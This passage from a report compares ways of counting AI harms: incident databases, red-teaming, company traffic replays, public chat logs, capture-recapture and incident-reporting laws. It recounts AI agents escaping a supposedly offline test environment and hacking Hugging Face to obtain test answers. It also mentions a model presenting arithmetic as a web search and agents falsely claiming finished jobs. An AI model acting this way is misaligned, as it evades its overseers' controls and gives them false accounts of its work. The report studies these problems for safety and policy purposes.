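| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content, which made up 44% of the risks they mentioned and 27% of incidents, and technical failures, which made up 37% of the risks and 24% of incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents, nearly four times the share of developers' mentions that concerned malicious use of any kind.

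Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot, but the developers' percentages should be read with caution. Most of the risk sections on Hugging Face are copies, and the comparison counts every copy, so a risk listed in one popular card can be counted many times. The percentages also don't measure how common developers expect each harm to be. A developer who mentions bias three times and fraud once may still expect more fraud.

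The incident percentages depend on which harms reach the news. If reporters were twice as likely to cover fraud and manipulation as other harms, the true share of fraud and manipulation would be about 8% instead of 15%. That is still double the developers' figure for all malicious use, so the finding that developers pay it little attention is fairly robust, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

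Rao and colleagues also trust the news more for some harms than for others. Researchers write much more about social and economic harms than the incident database would suggest, and Rao and colleagues accept the researchers' emphasis because slow harms rarely make the news. But they accept the database's emphasis on malicious use, which researchers write about less than the database would suggest. Both judgements may be right, but the second assumes that the news does not exaggerate malicious use.

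*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* assigns one main cause to each of its 1,331 child-related incidents. It attributes 779 (59%) to the way people or organisations deployed the system, 297 (22%) to misuse, 196 (15%) to the model's technical failures and 59 (4%) to the handling of private data. The researchers conclude that tests of the model alone cannot anticipate the harms most often documented for children.

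This conclusion is plausible, but the percentages are uncertain. The researchers agreed only moderately about causes and call those results provisional. And 1,143 of the incidents came from the OECD monitor, so they include only cases that made the news and may include repeats.

A good red team could also have caught some of the deployment failures. One of the study's examples is Snap's chatbot, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A tester with such an account could have found this before launch. The study is therefore stronger evidence against testing only the model than against red-teaming the finished product.

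### Finding a harm before it happens

Red-teaming is the only one of the four sources that can find a severe harm before release, and so before anyone suffers it. User reports and news stories usually begin with someone who has been harmed, and platform records begin with someone who has used the product. For some harms, such as a chatbot helping people make biological weapons, no source other than red-teaming is acceptable.

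Tests before release have already changed what companies do. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. Nobody can count the attacks these safeguards prevented, if any, because a prevented attack leaves no record. But the companies did not have to prove that the danger was common before acting on it.

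Red teams can also look for less obvious harms. Microsoft's testers have played users who were grieving, wanted mental health advice or said they intended to hurt themselves. They are working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for judging the responses. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. None of these early exercises led a company to withhold its model, although several companies took steps to reduce the risks.

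### The harms that tests favour

Red-teaming over-represents harms that testers can produce quickly and recognise in a single answer, such as insults or instructions for a crime. It also over-represents harms in English and those that require a determined attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that most safety research overlooks people who encounter harmful content by accident, although accidental exposure is probably worse than exposure someone has worked hard to get.

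Harms that develop slowly through a relationship with a system are the hardest to reproduce in a test. A companion chatbot can make a teenager dependent over several months without giving an answer that a tester would mark as unsafe. A tester who pretends to be lonely for an afternoon does not become dependent on the chatbot, though testers could simulate longer relationships. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, argue that benchmarks measure a system's immediate output and miss the effects of using it over time. They recommend studying ordinary use in places where people rely on the system, such as schools and hospitals.

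Institutional harms, which depend on what an organisation does with a system's output, are also easy to miss. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A laboratory test could have measured how often the detector makes such mistakes, but not how the school and the police would respond to a false alarm.

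## Studies that compare two sources on the same question

Comparing a weapons detector's error rate in the laboratory with police records of its false alarms would show how much the laboratory test leaves out. Researchers have rarely made such comparisons for AI harms. The most useful ones compare news reports with estimates from company data, difficult test prompts with real traffic, and public chat logs with private ones.

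### News reports and company data on self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to count the conversations in which an American user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. They made one count for 2024 and another for 2025, first from news databases and then from OpenAI's published figures.

The databases contained few cases. Excluding duplicates and composite stories, the OECD monitor had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases and three were composite stories. The other three were reports of safety tests in which chatbots gave testers harmful answers, so even a news database contains some red-team findings.

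The estimate from company data took three steps:

1. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many Americans use any chatbot each week, based on ChatGPT's worldwide users, the share of them in the United States (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic. The result rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied this by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
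3. They multiplied the conversations by the share that chatbots handle badly. They assumed 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model, and 8% from October, after OpenAI updated it.

The result was about 2.4 million badly handled conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The ratio of the two counts, one to 2.4 million in 2024, doesn't show what share of cases the news missed, because the counts are of different things. The cases in the news are mostly deaths and injuries, while the estimate is of chatbot responses, including those that merely failed to discourage someone. One person may also have dozens of these conversations. The studies of under-reporting in drug safety avoided this problem by comparing counts of the same reactions.

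To calculate such a rate here, an analyst would need to know how often a badly handled conversation leads to death or serious injury. If one in 100,000 did, the 4 million in 2025 would have led to 40 cases, and the three in the OECD monitor would be 7.5% of them. If one in a million did, there would have been four cases, and the monitor's three would be 75% of them. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, or how many of these people would have harmed themselves anyway.

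### Dividing by exposure

Both sources show an increase from 2024 to 2025, but the trend is different after dividing by the number of relevant conversations. The increase therefore may not mean that chatbots were becoming more dangerous for people in crisis.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | 3 times as many |
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
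| Badly handled conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share handled badly | 60% | 33% | down by almost half |
| News cases per million relevant conversations | 0.25 | 0.25 | none |

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that more people got a bad response in 2025, but that someone who raised the subject was less likely to get one. Using rough margins of error, they give this combination a 59% probability. They give a 10% probability that both exposure and the harm rate rose, and the remaining 32% covers results too close to call.

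The number of news cases grew exactly in proportion to the number of conversations, so the news cases show no improvement. This is only weak evidence against the estimate, because four cases are too few to distinguish a steady rate from one that halved.

Driverless cars show a similar pattern, with more crashes but fewer per mile. The evidence for that pattern is much stronger because only the mileage was estimated, whereas for self-harm both the number of conversations and the share handled badly are estimates.

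### Does the improvement survive a closer look?

The fall from 60% to 33% follows directly from the failure rates that Mengesha and colleagues assumed. They derived these rates from OpenAI's results on test conversations that the company had picked because they were likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

Using them for ordinary conversations almost certainly makes the totals too high. If chatbots failed a tenth as often in both years, they would have handled 240,000 conversations badly in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The share of conversations handled badly would have fallen from 6% to 3.3%, which is the same proportional drop, so overstating the failure rate by the same factor each year does not affect the trend.

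The exaggeration probably varied, however. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its difficult tests around cases where its existing models did not yet respond ideally. Older models therefore look especially bad on these tests, and a new model can look better even if it is no safer overall. GPT-4o's better replies on a second attempt in *DelusionEval* show how large this effect can be.

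The size of the improvement also depends on the version of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published about two weeks after the October addendum, compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 again and reported different results.

| Share of unsafe responses | October document: August model | October document: October model | November document: August model | November document: October model |
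|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who express an intent to harm themselves | 12.6% | 6.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 14.2% | 5.7% |

In the October document, failures fell by almost half for both instructions and intent, but in the November document they fell by 60% for instructions and not at all for intent. The models were the same, so the prompts or the grading must have changed.

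The case study also assumed a larger improvement than clinicians found. Its rates imply that the October model failed 87% less often than GPT-4o, while the clinicians' comparison found a 52% reduction. If the reduction were 52% and there was no improvement before October, the share handled badly in 2025 would be about 49% instead of 33%, and the total would be nearly 6 million. The share would still be lower than in 2024, but only slightly.

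OpenAI estimated that bad responses in ordinary traffic fell by 65% after the October update. This is the best evidence that the improvement was real, because it doesn't depend on difficult prompts. The evidence for the earlier improvement, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, is weaker. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 gave fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies, but that category only partly overlaps with this one. So the share of conversations handled badly probably fell, but by an uncertain amount.

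The claim that the total rose is weaker. It assumes that the weekly share of users having these conversations stayed at 0.15% for two years, although OpenAI published only one figure, in October 2025. If the true share in 2024 was 0.25% or more, perhaps because early users were different, the total did not rise. The estimate also applies ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, including companion apps, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users.

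Yearly totals also don't show the fall between July and December 2025. On the case study's assumptions, the number of badly handled conversations a week rose from about 31,000 in January 2024 to roughly 150,000 by July 2025, then fell to about 29,000 by December. With the clinicians' smaller improvement, the December figure would be about 105,000, still lower than in July. The yearly comparison shows only an increase, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period.

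### Difficult prompts and ordinary conversations

OpenAI's difficult prompts cover many harms besides self-harm, and the company uses the results when it decides whether to release a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked how well these prompts predict what happens after release, compared with a method they call deployment simulation, which replays ordinary conversations.

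For a replay, the researchers take a random sample of conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. Another AI model checks the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the same checker goes through the new model's real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

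The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who do not let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. All the researchers work at OpenAI, and only the company has the data needed to check the results.

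Difficult prompts were available for nine of the 20 behaviours. Across three changes of model, this gave 27 chances to predict whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction in 12 of those 13, and the difficult prompts in seven. The table shows some of the results.

| Behaviour and change of model | Real rate per 100,000 replies | Replay forecast per 100,000 replies | Failures on difficult prompts |
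|---|---|---|---|
| Support for extremism, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| Help with violent crime, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| Hateful content, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 38.0 → 17.8 | 37.9 → 27.6 | 15.9% → 2.1% |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |
| Unsafe help with self-harm, GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 5.0 → 3.7 | 6.2 → 5.5 | 4.7% → 1.3% |

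Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction, although the real rate changed each time. This is a serious flaw in the test, but OpenAI could fix it by writing harder prompts. Without the three extremism cases, the replays score nine out of ten and the difficult prompts seven out of ten, a gap that could easily be chance.

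Some of these rates are also based on few cases. The samples for the three older models contained roughly 200,000 conversations each, so a rate of 2 per 100,000 means about four bad replies. In the 14 comparisons where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of change correctly nine times and the replays eight. Ordinary conversations therefore seem better for predicting large changes, but the evidence is weaker than "12 against 7" suggests.

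For self-harm, failures on the difficult prompts fell by 72% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the real rate fell by only 26%. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on the prompts rose from 5.1% to 7.2%, while the real rate hardly changed. If difficult conversations exaggerated the earlier improvements in the same way, chatbots improved less than was assumed in the case study.

Difficult prompts can also give a misleading idea of which harms are common. In real conversations with GPT-5.4, disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed graphic violence, at 110.2 and 13.7 per 100,000 replies. On the difficult prompts, the model produced disallowed violence more than twice as often as disallowed sexual content, at 16.9% and 6.7%. A reader who sees the percentages side by side might use them to rank the harms, though OpenAI did not design the tests for that.

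### Where the replays failed

Williams and colleagues compared their replay-based forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simplest forecast, that every behaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The replay-based forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but they were no better overall on the study's main measure of accuracy.

The replays beat a forecast of no change on eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the other nine. A forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours chosen because they changed, and nobody knows before a release which ones those will be.

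The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The rate with GPT-5.2 had been 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies. The replays predicted that it would fall to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

The researchers traced most of their largest errors to the simulation. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 should have roughly reproduced the real rates, but it did not for the worst categories. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that runs ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect simulation.

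Williams and colleagues mostly underestimated the harms that concern mental health, which is worrying because low forecasts make a model look safer than it is. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 32.1. They predicted that it would reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 3.1 of every 100,000, and the real figure was 5.2. Their forecasts were too low for eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content in the study.

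Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold across the forecasts for the three newer models. At that size of error, the real rate for a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were a true test, because the researchers fixed them before looking at the results. They registered a first version before the release, but improved the simulation and revised the forecasts afterwards. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective and account for nine of the 13 large changes.

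### Two tests of emotional reliance

Tests on difficult prompts and on live traffic can give opposite results because they measure different abilities. Before releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI gave some users the new model and others the old one, and compared how often each model responded badly in sensitive conversations. For emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in this result. On the difficult prompts, the new model did slightly worse, with a failure rate of 21.5%, up from 18.8%.

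Both results may be right. The difficult tests typically use very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly, so they measure whether the new model can recover. Live traffic also includes conversations that never go wrong. A new model could be less likely to encourage dependence at the start but worse at correcting it later. In that case, the live result would be the better guide to how many people are affected, and the difficult test would be more informative about users already in trouble.

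Replays have the advantage that models rarely recognise them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was real or part of a test, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replays and at least 98.9% of the exchanges in six sets of conventional tests. The conventional tests included coding tasks and exam questions, which are easy to spot. OpenAI's difficult prompts come from real conversations and were not among the six sets, so this result does not explain why they did worse than the replays.

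Replays cannot replace red-teaming because they miss rare failures. OpenAI says they cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Public and private chat logs

Outsiders, who cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, can instead use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations, so they may have avoided sensitive subjects. They were also using much older models.

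Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat is useful despite these differences. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour in those replies with the rates in OpenAI's private traffic.

The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, because the real rates ranged from a few in a million replies to several in a hundred. It is too rough to show that a failure has become twice as common. If WildChat gave a rate of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 110 per 100,000.

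Recent private conversations gave better forecasts than WildChat. In a comparison of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with private data and 2.44 with WildChat. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a given behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

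WildChat did much worse on behaviour connected with agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools or works through many steps. For six such behaviours, including false claims to have finished a job, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of about fourfold that they report for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including these six. The two figures probably use different calculations, so the exact size of the gap is doubtful. But a gap would be unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% contain only a greeting.

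Outsiders face another obstacle because some checks depend on a model's private reasoning, the notes it writes before answering. These notes may show that the model invented a fact. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the checker, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error for one behaviour, presenting uncertain information as certain.

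Researchers can also use public logs to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. They then compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios involving deception, self-preservation and other serious risks. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order.

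Such close agreement is surprising because ordinary chats from 2023 have little in common with Petri's scenarios. Models that behave well in everyday conversations may also tend to behave well when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious explanation, that ordinary faults such as making things up largely determine Petri's overall score. Either way, the result concerns which models are safer overall and doesn't show which harms are most common, since two tests could rank the models identically even if one found mostly false information and the other mostly deception.

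Nobody outside the other three companies can check whether WildChat predicts how their models behave in real use, because that requires those companies' private rates. Sheahan and Carroll had private rates only from OpenAI.

### Comparisons that are still missing

These studies support using ordinary conversations, rather than difficult prompts, to estimate how often a known failure occurs, and they show that even old public chats can give a rough estimate. They provide much less evidence about harm. Williams and colleagues, like Sheahan and Carroll, checked their forecasts against replies that an AI model had labelled as bad, without knowing what happened to the people who received them. The self-harm case study included deaths and injuries, but only the few that reached the news.

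None of the three comparisons includes user reports. No published study appears to measure what share of the people in crisis in a company's logs ever complained, or how many complaints to a regulator or a support group became news stories. Moore and colleagues obtained chat logs from people who had reported harm, but a study that starts with reports cannot show how many similar users never reported anything. There also seems to be no study of whether red teams had already found the problems users later reported.

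Researchers have mostly used news reports to design red-team tests, rather than comparing the reports with what the tests find. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) cites several studies that used incident databases to choose which risk categories a safety test should cover. This can make the tests more realistic, but it also carries gaps in news coverage into the tests. Rao and colleagues compared incidents with the risks that developers describe, which differ from the failures that testers find.

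The most valuable missing study would resemble those that measured under-reporting of drug reactions. Researchers would start with people whose harm they had confirmed independently, such as hospital patients whose delusions involved a chatbot. They would then check how many had complained, appeared in the news or triggered a company's classifier, and whether a red team had found the same failure before release.

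## Ways to correct and combine the sources

Nobody has run that study. In the meantime, surveys and active surveillance can find people who never complained, and dividing harm counts by exposure makes trends easier to interpret. Statisticians can also estimate how many cases the existing lists have missed, and lawmakers can make companies report more of what they know.

### Estimating a total from two lists

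Capture-recapture is a method for estimating a hidden total from the overlap between two lists. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many fish in the next catch carry a mark. The same arithmetic works for people:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of cases on both.

Suppose a hospital has a list of 200 people whose delusions involved a chatbot, a helpline has a list of 150, and 60 people are on both. The hospital's list includes 60 of the helpline's 150 cases, or 40%. If it also includes 40% of all cases, there are 500 cases in total. The two lists together contain 290 different people, so an estimated 210 are on neither.

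The method assumes that people on one list are no more or less likely than anyone else to be on the other. It also assumes that the analyst can tell when two entries describe the same person. If misspelled names hid 20 of the 60 matches, the estimate would rise to 750.

Prominent events violate the independence assumption because they tend to appear on every list. Suppose 100 prominent events each have a 0.8 chance of appearing on each of two lists, while 900 obscure events each have a 0.1 chance.

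| | True number | On each list | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent events | 100 | 80 | 64 | 100 |
| Obscure events | 900 | 90 | 9 | 900 |
| All events in one calculation | 1,000 | 170 | 73 | about 396 |

An analyst who used one calculation for all the events would undercount them by more than 600, because the lists share so many prominent events that each appears to cover a large part of the total. Each covers only 17% of it.

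The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC probably overlap in this way, since both rely heavily on the press. They also share cases directly. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that AIAAIC was one of the AI Incident Database's top submitters, with 25 of the 657 incidents published by May 2024. Such copying lowers the estimate further. If the helpline added 30 names from the hospital's list, the lists would have 200 and 180 names with 90 in common, and the estimate would fall from 500 to 400.

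An estimate from two news databases is therefore likely to be too low, although failing to match records of the same case would raise it. Lists compiled from different kinds of sources should work better, such as federal crash reports and insurance claims for driverless cars. Even then, being on one list can make a case less likely to be on the other. If families who settle with an AI company agree not to talk to reporters, few cases will appear in both the company's files and the news, and the estimate will be too high.

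### Using more lists, as researchers of conflict deaths do

Researchers who count deaths in armed conflicts have a similar problem. The murder of a mayor may appear on every list of deaths, while the murder of a farmer in a remote village appears on none. The researchers often combine three or more lists, such as testimony to a truth commission and the files of human-rights groups, using a method called multiple systems estimation.

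A third list can reveal that the other two are not independent. In the example above, a third list compiled in the same way would also hold 170 events, and each of the other two lists would include 73 of them. About 52 of the 170 events would be on both of those lists, compared with about 31 if the two lists were independent.

Researchers can then use a model that allows some pairs of lists to overlap more than chance would predict. They can also divide the deaths by region, period or perpetrator and estimate each group separately. Dividing the events into prominent and obscure ones gives exactly the right total in the table.

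But dividing the data leaves fewer matches in each group. The estimate for obscure events rests on nine shared cases, and if chance had produced six, it would be 1,350 instead of 900. The models can also go badly wrong. One common model for three lists allows each pair to be linked and estimates the unseen events as follows:

events on no list = events on all three × product of the three "one list only" counts ÷ product of the three "exactly two lists" counts

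In the example, about 52 events are on all three lists, 76 are on each list alone, and 21 are on each pair of lists but not the third. The model estimates that roughly 2,500 events are on no list, but the true number is 657. It treats the overlap as a link between lists, when the overlap actually occurs because some events are more prominent than others.

Estimates of the death toll in Peru's conflict between 1980 and 2000 show how much the choice of model can matter. In 2003 Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission estimated that about 69,000 people had died or disappeared, although it had documented only roughly 24,000 cases. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendón reanalysed the data and got about 48,000, but statisticians who had worked on such estimates rejected his method. Even the lower estimate is about twice the documented number, so we can be much more confident that the lists missed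 a great many deaths than we can be in either total.

Capture-recapture could correct for AI harms that somebody noticed but a particular list missed. It cannot account for harms that have no chance of entering any list, such as the arrest of a man who never learns that software picked him out. It can also intrude heavily on privacy, because analysts need enough personal detail to match entries across lists, including entries about subjects such as psychosis or sexual deepfakes.

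### Reporting laws in December 2026

Laws that require companies to report incidents can add cases that no public list contains. The main ones differ greatly in what they cover.

| Law | Who must report | Which harms count | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | Providers of the most powerful models | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | No duty to publish reports |
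| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (mostly postponed to 2 December 2027) | Providers and deployers of systems for uses such as hiring and lending | The same serious incidents | No duty to publish reports |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
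| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | The same four kinds as in California | No duty to publish incident reports |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to set up channels for user complaints, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). Chinese companies must also report illegal content to the government, so their reports probably reflect what the state forbids more than harm to users.

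The American state laws set a very high threshold for mandatory reporting. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, which ranges by category from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

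A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much this definition can exclude. OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this under the state laws. Nobody was injured, and it is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company may have to investigate before it knows whether it must report, even though the report is meant to start the investigation.

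Many of the harms in the other sources would not count either. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, a cloned-voice scam or a wrongful arrest would normally fit none of the four categories. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that no case of AI agents breaking out and hacking other systems has clearly qualified so far. The state records will therefore over-represent disasters, which the authorities would probably hear about anyway.

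California's law also depends on how much computing power a developer used to train the model. If a company trains a capable model more efficiently and stays under the threshold, the law encourages but does not require reports about it, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the state's Office of Emergency Services has to review only the developers' reports.

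The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. It will not show which models were involved (CalMatters, 2025), and the reports behind it are exempt from the state's public-records law. Withholding these details protects trade secrets, but it also prevents researchers from matching the incidents with entries in other databases, as capture-recapture requires, or checking whether the summary includes a case they already know about.

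### What the European rules add and miss

The EU's definition covers more of the harms that ordinary people suffer. An incident can count if a system "directly or indirectly" leads to one person's death, according to the text quoted by DLA Piper (2025). It can also count if it breaches laws protecting fundamental rights. The reporting duty could therefore bring some biased decisions by lenders and employers into an official record for the first time.

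Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that amendments to the act postponed the main obligations for many high-risk systems, including the rules for classifying them, until December 2027. The separate duty to report incidents probably has little effect on these systems until then. Even afterwards, a bank that never compares its approval rates for men and women may find no bias to report.

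For general-purpose models, the duty to report serious incidents is already in force, but companies have to judge which incidents are serious. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the EU. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), the company had not filed a formal report on a separate incident, known as RubyGems, when the Commission discussed it with Euractiv. The number of reports therefore depends partly on how each company's lawyers read the law.

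Experts also disagree about what the law requires. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that similar incidents may not qualify in future. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report even that break-in. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

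Official incident reports may also miss failures of unreleased models. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (2026) notes that the reporting duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, but OpenAI said an internal research model was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. If companies don't have to report on internal models, the official record will under-represent failures of the most capable systems, which developers often use themselves before release.

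The European Commission does not have a full count of incidents either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU had been affected. It also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims. Building that capacity would probably increase the number of reports, even if incidents did not become more common.

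These laws mainly improve the disclosure step of the funnel. They can force a company to share what it knows, but they do much less to make it look for harm. Arnold and Llerena warn that a poorly designed disclosure duty can discourage companies from looking. If a company must report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do a superficial one or none.

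Reporting can leave users' privacy mostly intact, since most reports can describe what happened without naming a victim. But the public learns little if the authorities keep the reports to themselves, and none of these laws clearly gives outsiders usage figures to compare with the reports.

### What other industries have learned about reporting

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, rail, nuclear power, healthcare and pesticides. They compared the systems on seven features:

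- whether the goal is to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible
- who sends and who receives reports
- whether the system covers safety, security or violations of rights
- whether it accepts hazards and near misses as well as harm
- whether reporting is mandatory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what happens after a report arrives

Wei and Heim found that learning from incidents and holding companies accountable often require opposite choices in the design of a reporting system. Engineers are less willing to volunteer information if they expect their company to be fined, but a regulator that never imposes fines has little power over a careless company. Few systems do both well, so Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need a separate system for each purpose.

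The most admired system for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and other aviation workers send voluntary reports. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, removes identifying details and passes on the lessons. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

The same design failed on the railways. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined NASA's confidential system for reporting close calls on trains, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, because these companies compete fiercely, share little about their models and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

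Protection from penalties probably increases reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report for a lawsuit. People may not do what they say in a survey, but fear of blame is also one of the standard reasons for not reporting drug reactions. The protection can hurt victims, who may need those reports to prove their case.

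Anonymous reporting helps people who fear retaliation, such as an employee who knows their company has ignored complaints about its chatbot. But investigators may not be able to ask an anonymous reporter for details, and analysts may not know whether three reports describe three incidents or one. Confidential reporting is a reasonable compromise, because the organisation that receives a report knows who sent it and can follow up before removing the name.

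Counting near misses as well as harms can provide much more evidence. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, a type of failure that injures two people a year would also produce about 600 near misses, enough to show a pattern long before the injuries did. Near misses are also less sensitive to report because nobody was hurt. But people can report a near miss only if they notice that something almost went wrong, so these reports will still under-represent slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot.

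Mandatory reporting works only if companies cannot easily avoid it through narrow definitions or exemptions. Some American states let companies stay silent about stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The requirement to show deception or a higher risk of catastrophe could give AI companies a similar way to avoid reporting.

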